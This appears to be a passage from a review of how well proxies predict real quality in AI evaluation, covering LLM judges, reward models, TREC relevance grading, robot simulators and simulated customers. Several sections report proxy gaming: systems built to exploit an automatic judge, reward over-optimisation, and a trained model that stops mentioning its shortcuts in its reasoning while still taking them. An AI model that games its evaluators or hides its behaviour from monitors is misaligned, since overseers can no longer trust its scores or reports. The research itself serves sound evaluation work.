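A team that accepts a 10% risk therefore has a threshold of 2.94 points. Only 14% of changes reach it, and another 6% do badly enough to reject at the same risk. The other 80% still need an A/B test, even though the true effects on the proxy and the gold standard correlate at 0.77.

The risk also depends on how often changes help. In this example, 43% of changes bring no gain or do harm. If nearly all of them helped, a gain on even a weakly correlated proxy would seldom occur without a gain on the gold standard, as Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note for treatments with large benefits.

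Judge bias is a bigger threat when comparing two versions of a system than when ranking very different models, because most changes to a system have small effects. Suppose the true share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because of the new style. It also wrongly passes 5% of each version's bad replies. The score then falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, so a real gain of two points looks like a small loss. Testing more replies would make the team more confident in this wrong result without correcting it.

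Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change. Within each class, the effects on the proxy and the gold standard are unrelated, but one class has higher average effects on both. Pooling the two classes gives an R² of 0.81. If prompt edits usually achieve little and model replacements a lot, a company's records could show the same pattern even though the proxy would be useless for choosing between two prompts. A correlation across models of very different ability is an extreme case of this mixing.

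Noise has the opposite effect and makes the relation look weaker than it is. In the support example, the true R² is 0.6, but a team that ignored measurement error would find about 0.24. A weak relation in a company's records may therefore mean only that its A/B tests were small.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a news site that tested rival headlines on its readers. A GPT-4o-mini judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the gold standard was how many readers clicked. The R² was 0.023 after correction for noise, and the threshold was 134 points on a scale that ends at 100, so every change would have needed an A/B test. This is hardly a fair test of LLM judges, because a clear headline doesn't necessarily attract clicks, but it shows that a precise proxy can predict almost nothing about the gold standard.

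Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report a more encouraging result for an agent that helps customers of the bank Nubank find a missing bank card. They compared ten versions of the agent with the original. The versions with the largest falls in judged failures, about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest rise in customer satisfaction, 37 points. A version with almost no improvement on the proxy had almost no rise in customer satisfaction.

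This is good evidence that the judges were measuring something customers cared about. It is weaker evidence about the next change, because every version was compared with the same original, and subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the correlation. Successive versions also accumulated features, as in the invented example at the start. Correlating the changes in the two scores from each version to the next would be a better test. The team had also used the judges to discard unpromising versions, so nobody learned whether customers would have liked them.

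That blind spot grows once a team starts releasing changes based on the proxy alone, because it no longer sees gold-standard results for the changes it trusts most. Schultzberg recommends still running an A/B test on a random share of those changes.

### Reward models and the models trained on them

Research on reward models comes closest to a set of clinical trials. A developer can train copies of one language model with different reward models and see which copy people prefer. Each reward model corresponds to a treatment, and its benchmark score is the surrogate for people's preferences.

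Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this with nine reward models to build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top choice for every prompt with another of the 16 answers, then trained a copy of Llama to prefer the top choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and a few unmodified ones.

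The researchers also measured how well each reward model agreed with earlier human votes. *Accuracy* is how often the model preferred the same answer as the voter. The ranking correlation compares the model's ranking of 20 chatbots with the voters' ranking. The table gives both measures for difficult prompts, taken from Frick, Li and colleagues' summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Ranking correlation (Spearman) | Arena score after training |
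|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Over these nine, the correlation with the final Arena score is 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for the ranking correlation. Skywork Gemma was the best at ranking the chatbots and the worst at picking the preferred answer. The model trained on it scored 1173, slightly below the original Llama's 1178. Frick and colleagues found the same pattern over their full set of prompts, and their best measures correlated with the final scores at nearly 0.8.

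The likely explanation is that training uses a reward model to choose between answers from the same language model, so the ability to rank chatbots by average quality doesn't help. Frick and colleagues suggest choosing reward models by accuracy for training and by ranking correlation for evaluation, which fits what studies of LLM judges found about single answers and averages.

Nine reward models are too few to establish much more than that. The 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.71 and −0.69 to 0.63 for the correlation of −0.05, so the two overlap. The correlation of nearly 0.8 is also the highest from many combinations of measure and topic. RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the final scores, but the researchers had chosen reward models that did well on it, and restricting the range this way makes a negative correlation much more likely. They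 used one base model and one training method, and they caution that others may behave differently.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as with cholesterol, the same surrogate can work for one kind of intervention and not for another. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no training. Across 113 reward models, scores on the paper's benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked from sets of 16. When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, the benchmark identified the worst of them, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Some high-scoring reward models didn't help at all, mostly because they had been built from a different base model than the one being trained.

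Several later papers propose better surrogates:

- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained models with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, and accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained over 60%.
- *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained on it. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also takes the reward model's reasoning into account.
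- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting model the "proxy gap", and reports that its own benchmark predicts that quality better than others do.

These papers address the right question, but each found that its own measure performed best, so researchers with no stake in the measures need to replicate the results. The 0.37 may also be partly due to range restriction, since the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%.

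### Differences between drugs and training changes

The medical analogy is weakest on the question of which interventions are comparable. Drugs of one class work in similar ways, and a trial-level association can hold for that class for years. A training change, by contrast, can affect a model's style, knowledge and willingness to answer all at once, and the base model may be replaced within months. Schultzberg's method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which he calls the strongest assumption in the paper.

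A large software company may run hundreds of A/B tests, whereas the breast cancer analyses had 8 and 12 trials. The company may need that many, judging by Schultzberg's simulations, in which teams aimed to have at most 5% of the changes they released on the proxy alone turn out useless or harmful. With 100 past changes to learn from, 20% of teams exceeded that limit, and with 400, 6% did. A company can also withdraw a bad update the next day, so it can reasonably accept more risk than a drug regulator would.

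In a clinical trial, doctors measure the surrogate and the outcome in the same patient. Offline evaluations score answers to test prompts, while A/B tests measure outcomes in customers, so there is often no individual-level association to measure. This matters little, because Schultzberg proves that neither the individual-level nor the trial-level association implies the other. A more serious difference is that death is an unambiguous outcome, whereas a user's vote or satisfaction score may depend on the same surface polish as the judge's score. In that case, even a perfect trial-level association would only predict gains in polish.

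Finally, a model trained on a proxy adjusts to that proxy, whereas a drug's chemistry doesn't adjust to the blood test used to assess it. Training selects changes because they raise the proxy. The relation between the proxy and the gold standard may not hold for these changes if it was estimated from changes made for other reasons.

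## When systems are built or selected to satisfy the proxy

People usually quote Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a proxy, this means a correlation measured on models that were not tuned to the proxy may not hold for models that were. This can happen in several ways, some much more damaging than others.

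*Selection on noise* is the mildest of these problems. Part of the top model's lead on a proxy is usually due to noise. If scores are normally distributed and the proxy's correlation with the gold standard is 0.9, the candidate that scores highest on the proxy out of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.38 above it on the gold standard. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 3.24 and 2.92. The gap widens, but the average gold-standard score keeps rising, so this kind of noise never makes it harmful to select from more candidates.

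*Pushing systems outside the observed range* can lower their quality. Suppose a judge's scores rise steadily with the length of an answer, while people's ratings follow 40 + 20L − 2L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. Models that write 100, 200, 300 and 400 words get ratings of 58, 72, 82 and 88, which correlate at 0.98 with the judge's scores. But people's ratings peak at 500 words. A model trained to raise the judge's scores might write 900 words and get a rating of 58, the same as the model that wrote 100.

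*Exploiting a known flaw* doesn't require an extreme answer. If a judge gives full marks to any answer that claims an expert has checked it, and existing models rarely make that claim, the flaw barely affects the correlation. A developer who knows about the flaw can raise any answer's score by adding the claim, and training can produce the same behavior by accident. LLM judges have even given high scores to answers with no content.

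Search engine researchers have argued about these problems in unusual detail, because some of them proposed to replace their gold standard outright.

### The proposal to replace TREC's assessors

At TREC, the annual search evaluation, teams run their systems on a shared set of queries and submit ranked lists of documents or passages. The organisers pool the top results for each query, and assessors grade the pool for relevance. One common score, nDCG@20, adds up the grades of a system's first 20 results, dividing each grade by log₂(position + 1) so that earlier results count more. It then divides this sum by the highest possible sum, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

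Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, cite one year in which assessors spent more than 700 hours judging relevance for 50 queries, at a cost of about $15,000. They had GPT-3.5 regrade the 10,828 judged passages from a 2021 TREC competition for about $112, then rescored the 63 competing systems with the new grades. Kendall's tau between the human and automatic rankings was 0.86, and the same system came first in both. Agreement on the relevance of individual passages was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two sets of human judgments in an earlier study.

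Despite the high tau, most of the paper's eleven authors did not think full automation was the best path to credible research. Their main reason was that search systems serve people, so human judgment has to be the ultimate standard. They also warned of *circularity*. A model that can grade passages can also rank them, so a team could build the judge into its search system and get an inflated, possibly perfect, score. Systems that work very differently from the judge might get unfairly low scores.

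Even if a good judge is too expensive to run on every search result, a system can use it to reorder only the top few, as Faggioli and colleagues argue. The judge could have extra information that the systems lack, but if people have to supply it, human work is still necessary, and if a program can collect it, a search system can too.

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used TREC's 2024 competition on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems find passages for a language model to use in its answers. Their judge was UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft's Bing uses, running on GPT-4o. The queries came from recent Bing logs, so GPT-4o's training data was unlikely to include relevance grades for them. UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 queries, and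 assessors independently graded passages for 27 of them. The table gives tau for the 77 submitted sets of results.

| Score | Tau, averaged scores over 27 queries | Tau on one query, average |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Recall@100 is the share of relevant passages that a system ranks in its top 100. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring a system's overall effectiveness. Ian Soboroff, one of those colleagues, had argued against such judgments earlier the same year.

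They also had assessors correct UMBRELA's grades on other queries and found no obvious benefit from the extra work. But these assessors saw UMBRELA's grade before giving their own, and their average tau with UMBRELA on one query was 0.72 rather than 0.55. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites research in which people who saw a machine's answer first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. The corrected grades are therefore not an independent check on UMBRELA.

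### The reply from Clarke and Dietz

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, who had both worked on the 2023 warning, point out in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that a tau of 0.89 is hardly stronger evidence than the earlier 0.86. They also object that the 0.89 figure includes some very poor systems. Without the bottom 15 of 75, tau was 0.84. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, which means that about 24% of pairs were in the wrong order. UMBRELA's top-ranked system would have come fifth with human grades.

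Researchers who reuse TREC data usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so the top 20 matter most to them. But range restriction would lower tau in this group with any judge. If the scores were normally distributed and UMBRELA's errors were equally large for all systems, tau among the top 20 would be roughly 0.75. The actual tau is 0.51, possibly because UMBRELA is less accurate on strong systems, or because their scores are closer together than a normal distribution implies.

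Human grades are noisy too, especially with only 27 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues found that tau for nDCG@20 fell to 0.77 on average when they used a third of those queries, so with a few hundred queries tau might have been higher than 0.89. Faggioli and colleagues cite a tau of 0.90 between rankings from two sets of human judgments in an earlier experiment that used a different score. By that standard, UMBRELA did about as well overall as a second panel of people. But no second panel graded the 2024 queries, so nobody knows how closely two panels would have agreed about the top 20. The 0.51 is therefore a good reason not to use UMBRELA to pick a winner, but it doesn't show that another group of assessors would do better.

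Stronger evidence comes from a system that Clarke's team entered in the competition specifically to exploit automatic grading. It pooled the top 20 results from 15 ordinary search runs and had GPT-4o grade them, using a different prompt from UMBRELA's. GPT-4o then compared the top-graded passages in pairs. The system ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades. This is only one system, but the team predicted the direction of the error in advance. The system also didn't need UMBRELA's exact prompt, so keeping a prompt secret may not be much protection.

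The same team's other entry used a language model to reorder the results of the organisers' baseline system. The reordering raised the rank from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA's grades and from 9th to 4th with human grades. Building a judge into a system can therefore produce a real improvement or a mostly false one.

### If every system used the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order among passages with the same grade. They then scored the re-sorted results with both UMBRELA's grades and the human grades.

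| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, re-sorted results |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | | −0.40 |

The tau of −0.40 that has attracted attention comes from only ten pairs of systems, three of which were in the right order. A random order would do at least as badly about 24% of the time. Among the top 20, tau fell by only 0.07. The fall from 0.84 to 0.63 is more substantial, but range restriction may explain part of it, since sorting every list by the same grades makes the systems more alike.

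The score inflation is harder to dispute. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 nDCG with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Anyone who saw only the automatic scores would conclude that the task was almost solved.

The best argument for UMBRELA comes from the same simulation. Re-sorting consistently improved the systems' scores under human grades, so optimising for the proxy made search results better. Clarke and Dietz agree, but argue that this is why UMBRELA can't remain the measure. Developers have a strong reason to build a useful judge into their systems, and once they do, its grades mostly show how closely a system follows the judge.

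This argument seems right, but it doesn't refute everything Upadhyay and colleagues claimed. Their tau of 0.89 is good evidence that UMBRELA could have scored the 2024 competition, in which few systems used anything like it. It is weak evidence that UMBRELA could score later competitions whose teams know it will be used.

### Differences that count as significant

A researcher who claims an improvement usually has to show that it is statistically significant, and a high tau doesn't guarantee that automatic judgments will agree with human ones about significance. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) tested this on five years of TREC data in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. Human assessors had graded some of each year's queries, and other researchers had used GPT-4 to grade the rest. Otero and colleagues tested every pair of systems for a significant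 difference with each set of grades.

With equal numbers of queries, 68–94% of the differences that were significant with human grades were also significant with automatic grades, depending on the year and the score. But 36–72% of the pairs that were not significantly different with human grades were significantly different with automatic ones. With all the automatically graded queries, which were far more numerous, that range rose to 54–94%.

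Otero and colleagues call these cases false positives, which is too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are equally good. Suppose two systems differ by an amount that a test on 50 queries detects half the time. If two human panels each graded a different set of 50 queries, the second would find a significant difference in half the cases where the first did not, so the "false positive" rate would be 50% even with no language model involved. Since the human and automatic grades in the study covered different queries, it needed a comparison between two human panels to show how much of the disagreement came from GPT-4.

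Faggioli and colleagues compared the two kinds of grades on the same queries and found the opposite tendency. With mean average precision as the score, GPT-3.5's grades separated 65% of pairs, compared with 72% for human grades.

Using more queries is still risky if developers have tuned their systems to the judge. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge scores one 0.01 too high on nDCG, and the measured difference varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 50 queries, the bias is about half a standard error and will rarely matter. With 1,000 queries, it is 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Cheap grading makes tests this large affordable, so even a slight advantage from tuning to the judge can look like a proven improvement.

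Otero and colleagues' rankings support Clarke and Dietz's concern about the best systems. A version of tau that gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking was lower than ordinary tau in all five years, for both scores they used. Some systems moved more than 40 places.

### Evidence from later TREC data

The organisers of the 2025 competition kept both kinds of grading. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares human grades on 22 queries with those from a group of language models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It describes the automatic method as a reliable surrogate for overall scores, but reports larger disagreements on individual queries.

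In their results for 46 sets of search results, the two rankings again agree less closely at the top. On nDCG@30, the same ten sets lead both rankings and the same one comes first, but 11 of the 45 pairs among them are in a different order, which gives a tau of 0.51. These swaps are less worrying than the tau suggests, because ten of the eleven are among six sets whose human scores are within 0.013 of one another. With 22 queries, the human grades probably can't separate those six either.

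The 2025 results also provide some evidence against a strong bias towards related models. The organisers' entry reordered its results with RankQwen3-32B, and one of the judges was a version of Qwen3, yet the entry came seventh in both rankings. Using several different models as judges may have helped, though one entry isn't enough to show that.

Assessors also make mistakes that a judge avoids. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied whether cited passages supported the sentences in 45 systems' answers. Assessors who couldn't see GPT-4o's labels gave the same label 56% of the time, but tau between the system rankings from the two sets of labels was at least 0.88. Another person then relabelled a sample of the disagreements and matched GPT-4o in 51% of cases and the original assessor in 31%. Some assessors had apparently missed supporting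 text in the middle or at the end of a passage. This is a good reason not to treat every disagreement as the judge's error, but it doesn't show how the judge would perform on systems designed to satisfy it.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly. It used eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results, as judges on TREC data from 2019 to 2023. Many agreed well with assessors about the submitted systems. On the 2022 data, for example, a re-ranker called Rank1-14B had a tau of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for UMBRELA. Each re-ranker then judged nine new systems, consisting of a plain keyword search and the same search followed by each of the eight re-rankers.

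Each judge tended to rank its own re-ranker first and closely related models next. RankLLaMA-7B and RankLLaMA-13B, for example, each ranked itself first and the other second. This happened without anyone trying to cheat, because a re-ranker puts the passages it scores as most relevant at the top and so gives its own list a high grade.

The human scores in this test probably underrate the Rank1 systems, because assessors had graded only 71% to 88% of the passages in those systems' top ten, compared with about 95% or more for the others. The missing grades don't explain why the two RankLLaMA models swap places depending on which one is judging.

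Hiding the evaluation's details is a partial defence. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a report-writing system called Crucible to test how much a system gains from knowing those details. The evaluation it targeted checks each sentence of a report for key facts that assessors have listed in advance, and checks whether the cited document supports the sentence. In one version, Crucible ran the judge's prompts on its draft sentences and discarded those that failed. In another, it received the assessors' list of facts. Dietz and colleagues report that near-perfect scores are possible when a system knows or can predict parts of the evaluation.

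Giving Crucible the exact list is an extreme case, and a report that covers those facts might also please a human reader. But the result matters more as organisers start using language models to draft such lists, because a system that uses a similar model could produce much of the same list without being given it.

### How much optimisation a proxy tolerates

Training a model on a judge's scores for weeks puts much more optimization pressure on the proxy than re-sorting a list once. Whether the proxy stays accurate under that pressure depends largely on rare errors, which have little effect on its correlation with the gold standard.

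Suppose a model writes several answers and a judge picks the one it scores highest. For ordinary answers, the judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with true quality, which is normally distributed. One answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always gets the top score, and its true quality is three standard deviations below the mean. The table gives the average true quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations from the mean.

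| Answers to choose from | Quality without the trick | Chance that a trick answer wins | Quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1% | 1.34 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 10% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 63% | −0.82 |

Quality peaks at about 70 answers and then declines. With 1,000, the chosen answer is on average worse than one picked at random, although the judge is as accurate as before on 99.9% of answers. A validation study of 500 random answers would have a 61% chance of including no trick answers.

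Researchers call this decline *over-optimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model as the gold standard and smaller ones trained on its labels as proxies. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score typically rose, levelled off and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the gain in gold score followed

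gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers differ statistically from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back to zero. The formula is useful because it treats a proxy's reliability as something that gets used up by optimisation. However, α and β have to be measured with the gold standard, and a correlation across existing models doesn't reveal them.

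Training can also exploit a gap in what the proxy measures. Suppose a developer wants a model to take fewer shortcuts, and penalises it for each one mentioned in its written reasoning. The model can reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Before training, it takes 30 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them, so its written reasoning is a fairly good guide to its behaviour. After training, it takes 28 and mentions five. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by 75%, but actual shortcuts have fallen by only about 7%.

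Using one judge for training and another for the final evaluation helps only if the two have different weaknesses. In the study of cited passages, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the assessors on the disputed cases, so a system tuned to either model might also score well with the other.

Dietz and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to modify existing systems to exploit the judge and then check whether its scores still agree with people's. For chatbots, a team could have each validation model write 16 answers to every prompt, let the judge choose one, and ask people to rate the chosen answers. If people's ratings rise along with the judge's, and both still rank the models in the same order, the judge still works under at least that much selection. The team could then repeat the test with 64 or 256 answers.

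## Simulated environments and simulated users

Unlike an LLM judge, which scores finished work, a simulated environment affects the work itself, because each action the model takes changes its next input. If a simulated drawer opens too easily, a robot that would have got stuck carries on to the next step. If a simulated customer volunteers an order number, a customer-service agent never has to ask for it. Scoring can then add further errors.

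For a robot, a simulator replaces trials on hardware. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one robot model whose evaluation took 2,500 attempts and 100 hours of human work. For a software agent, a simulator replaces live systems, such as a shop's order database, where a wrong refund would cost real money, and it can also replace the shop's customers.

A simulator's errors can build up during an attempt, and they affect some models more than others. Suppose a simulator has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt at each step, for example by making an object vanish. A slow robot that needs 60 steps and succeeds 90% of the time in reality will succeed only 49% of the time in this simulator. A faster robot that needs 20 steps and succeeds 75% of the time in reality will succeed 61% of the time there. The simulator ranks the worse robot first, although the simulator's error rate per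 step is the same for both.

### Sliding along walls

The practice of checking simulators against reality is most developed in robotics. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied robots navigating to a given point in an unfamiliar room. They scanned a laboratory room in 3D, imported the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation models in both the real room and the simulated one, with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles. The real trials took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones take less than a minute.

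Their *simulation-to-reality correlation* is Pearson's r between the models' simulated and real scores. They calculated it for the success rate and for SPL, a score that also rewards short routes. They first used the settings of a 2019 competition held entirely in Habitat, then looked for settings that raised the correlation.

| | Competition settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
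| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order on SPL (of 36) | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated SPL (0.57 in reality) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The two columns differ only in what happens in a collision. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall, as many video games do. Models learned to take shortcuts by sliding, but the real robot stops when it touches something.

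Learned cheating can't be the whole explanation, though. Six of the nine models had trained with sliding switched off, and five of those six still had a higher SPL with it on. Sliding also made the task so easy that nearly every model had a simulated success rate close to 100%, while their real-world success rates varied widely.

The correlation of 0.844 is probably a little optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the best one for the same nine models. With so few models, the 95% interval is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97. The best setting had no random error in the robot's movements, although real robots never move exactly as instructed, so a simulator can predict well without being realistic in every respect. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of those errors may have been wrong.

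### SIMPLER and rank violation

Kadian and colleagues' models had trained in the simulator and could adapt to its flaws. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested robot arms whose policies had learned from real data. A *policy* here is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In their simulator, SIMPLER, they adjusted the simulated arm's joints until it followed the same path as the real arm when given the same commands. They also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects.

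They wanted a measure of ranking errors that takes their size into account. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 80% and 78% hardly matters and may only reflect noise in the real trials, but Kendall's tau penalises it as much as swapping policies at 78% and 50%. Their measure is the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. Write R_i for policy i's real success rate and N for the number of policies:

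RankViolation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if simulation and reality order i and j differently, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j RankViolation(i, j)

For each policy, MMRV takes the most serious swap that involves it, then averages these over all policies. Lower is better. Here are two invented simulators that each swap one pair:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
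| A | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| B | 78% | 65% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Kendall's tau is 0.67 for both simulators. Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which differ by 0.02, so its MMRV is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.01. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which differ by 0.28, so its MMRV is 0.14.

Over three tasks and six policies on one of Google's robots, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average Pearson correlation of 0.924. It did much better than a cheaper check, how closely a policy predicts the movements in recorded demonstrations, which had an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308. But three of the six policies were one model at different stages of training, including the very beginning, and a simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to tell those apart.

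MMRV can also be misleading when policies perform similarly. It can't exceed the gap between the best and worst real success rates, so if all the policies are within five points of each other, even a simulator that ranks them in reverse has an MMRV of at most 0.05, which looks better than SIMPLER's 0.056. Since range restriction makes a correlation look worse but MMRV look better, a validation study should report both, along with the spread of the real scores.

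*AutoEval* (2025) later compared SIMPLER with real trials and found that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy. The policy Open-π0 did very poorly in simulation at putting a toy eggplant in a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. *AutoEval* proposes making the gold standard less laborious instead, by having real robots run and score their own trials. This reduced the evaluators' time by more than 99%.

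### Video models as simulators

In a simulator like SIMPLER, someone has to build every object and estimate how it moves. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used video models instead. The video model gets the current camera images and the robot's next movement, and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these to choose another movement, and the process repeats. Then a person or a language model that can interpret images scores the resulting video. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested an early version of this method and found that it preserved the relative ranking of policies, but that realistic interaction with objects was still difficult.

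In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the highest correlation with real trials. They tested eight policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real robots, starting each simulated attempt from the first camera images of a real one. The simulated scores correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). The 4,186 simulated attempts used about 100 hours of computing time on one high-end chip.

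Jeon and colleagues adjusted their scoring for the simulator's mistakes. If a robot picks up the right object and the video model then makes it vanish, a pass/fail judge counts the trial as the robot's failure. They had GPT-4o look for such faults in the view from the robot's wrist and score the robot's progress from 0 to 5 in the other views, so that the robot gets credit for what it did before the fault. This correction is sensible, but an average progress score is not a success rate, so the high correlation doesn't show that RoboWorld can predict how often a robot will succeed.

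In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video model Veo to a two-armed robot and compared predicted and real success rates for eight policies. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relation with the real ones but were consistently too low. The researchers then tested the best policy further by changing the background, adding distracting toys or introducing unfamiliar objects. Across these conditions, the Pearson correlation was 0.86 and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.06, but the predictions were again too low.

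Simulated scores can also be too high. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), they were slightly higher than real-world scores, although the two correlated strongly on all four tasks. A developer therefore has to measure the gap for the video simulator in use rather than apply a standard correction to all of them.

After comparing seven video models, Ma and colleagues concluded that following the robot's movements faithfully over a long attempt matters more in a video simulator than short-term visual realism. They had people compare complete simulated attempts with real ones and score them on a four-point scale. A video with visible distortions got 2 points if it ended in the right outcome, while a convincing video with the wrong outcome got 1.

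Some high correlations were measured without real robots. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 between its video model and a conventional simulator across successive versions of a single policy. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) also uses a simulator as its reference, with five checkpoints from one training run. These are reasonable development tests, but they don't account for any error in the conventional simulator. A survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), adds that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that encounters new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

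### Simulated customers

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to book a particular flight. The agent talks to the customer and changes records in a mock database, following the company's rules, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Researchers can put a person in the customer's place while leaving everything else the same.

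Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, across all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

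Asking a model to act more like a person isn't an easy solution. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings about the human customers. Some of its behavior became more human, but the gap between the agent's success rates with GPT-5-mini and with people, averaged across difficulty levels, grew from 18 to 29 points.

They also found that the automatic check's results often differed from the customers' ratings. Customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. These ratings can be wrong too, since a customer may not notice a wrong entry in the database. But a team that replaces simulated users with real people and keeps the automatic check still relies on part of the simulation.

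A small difference in the average can hide large errors on particular tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, chosen so that an agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% with human customers in the United States, but the typical gap within a difficulty level was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

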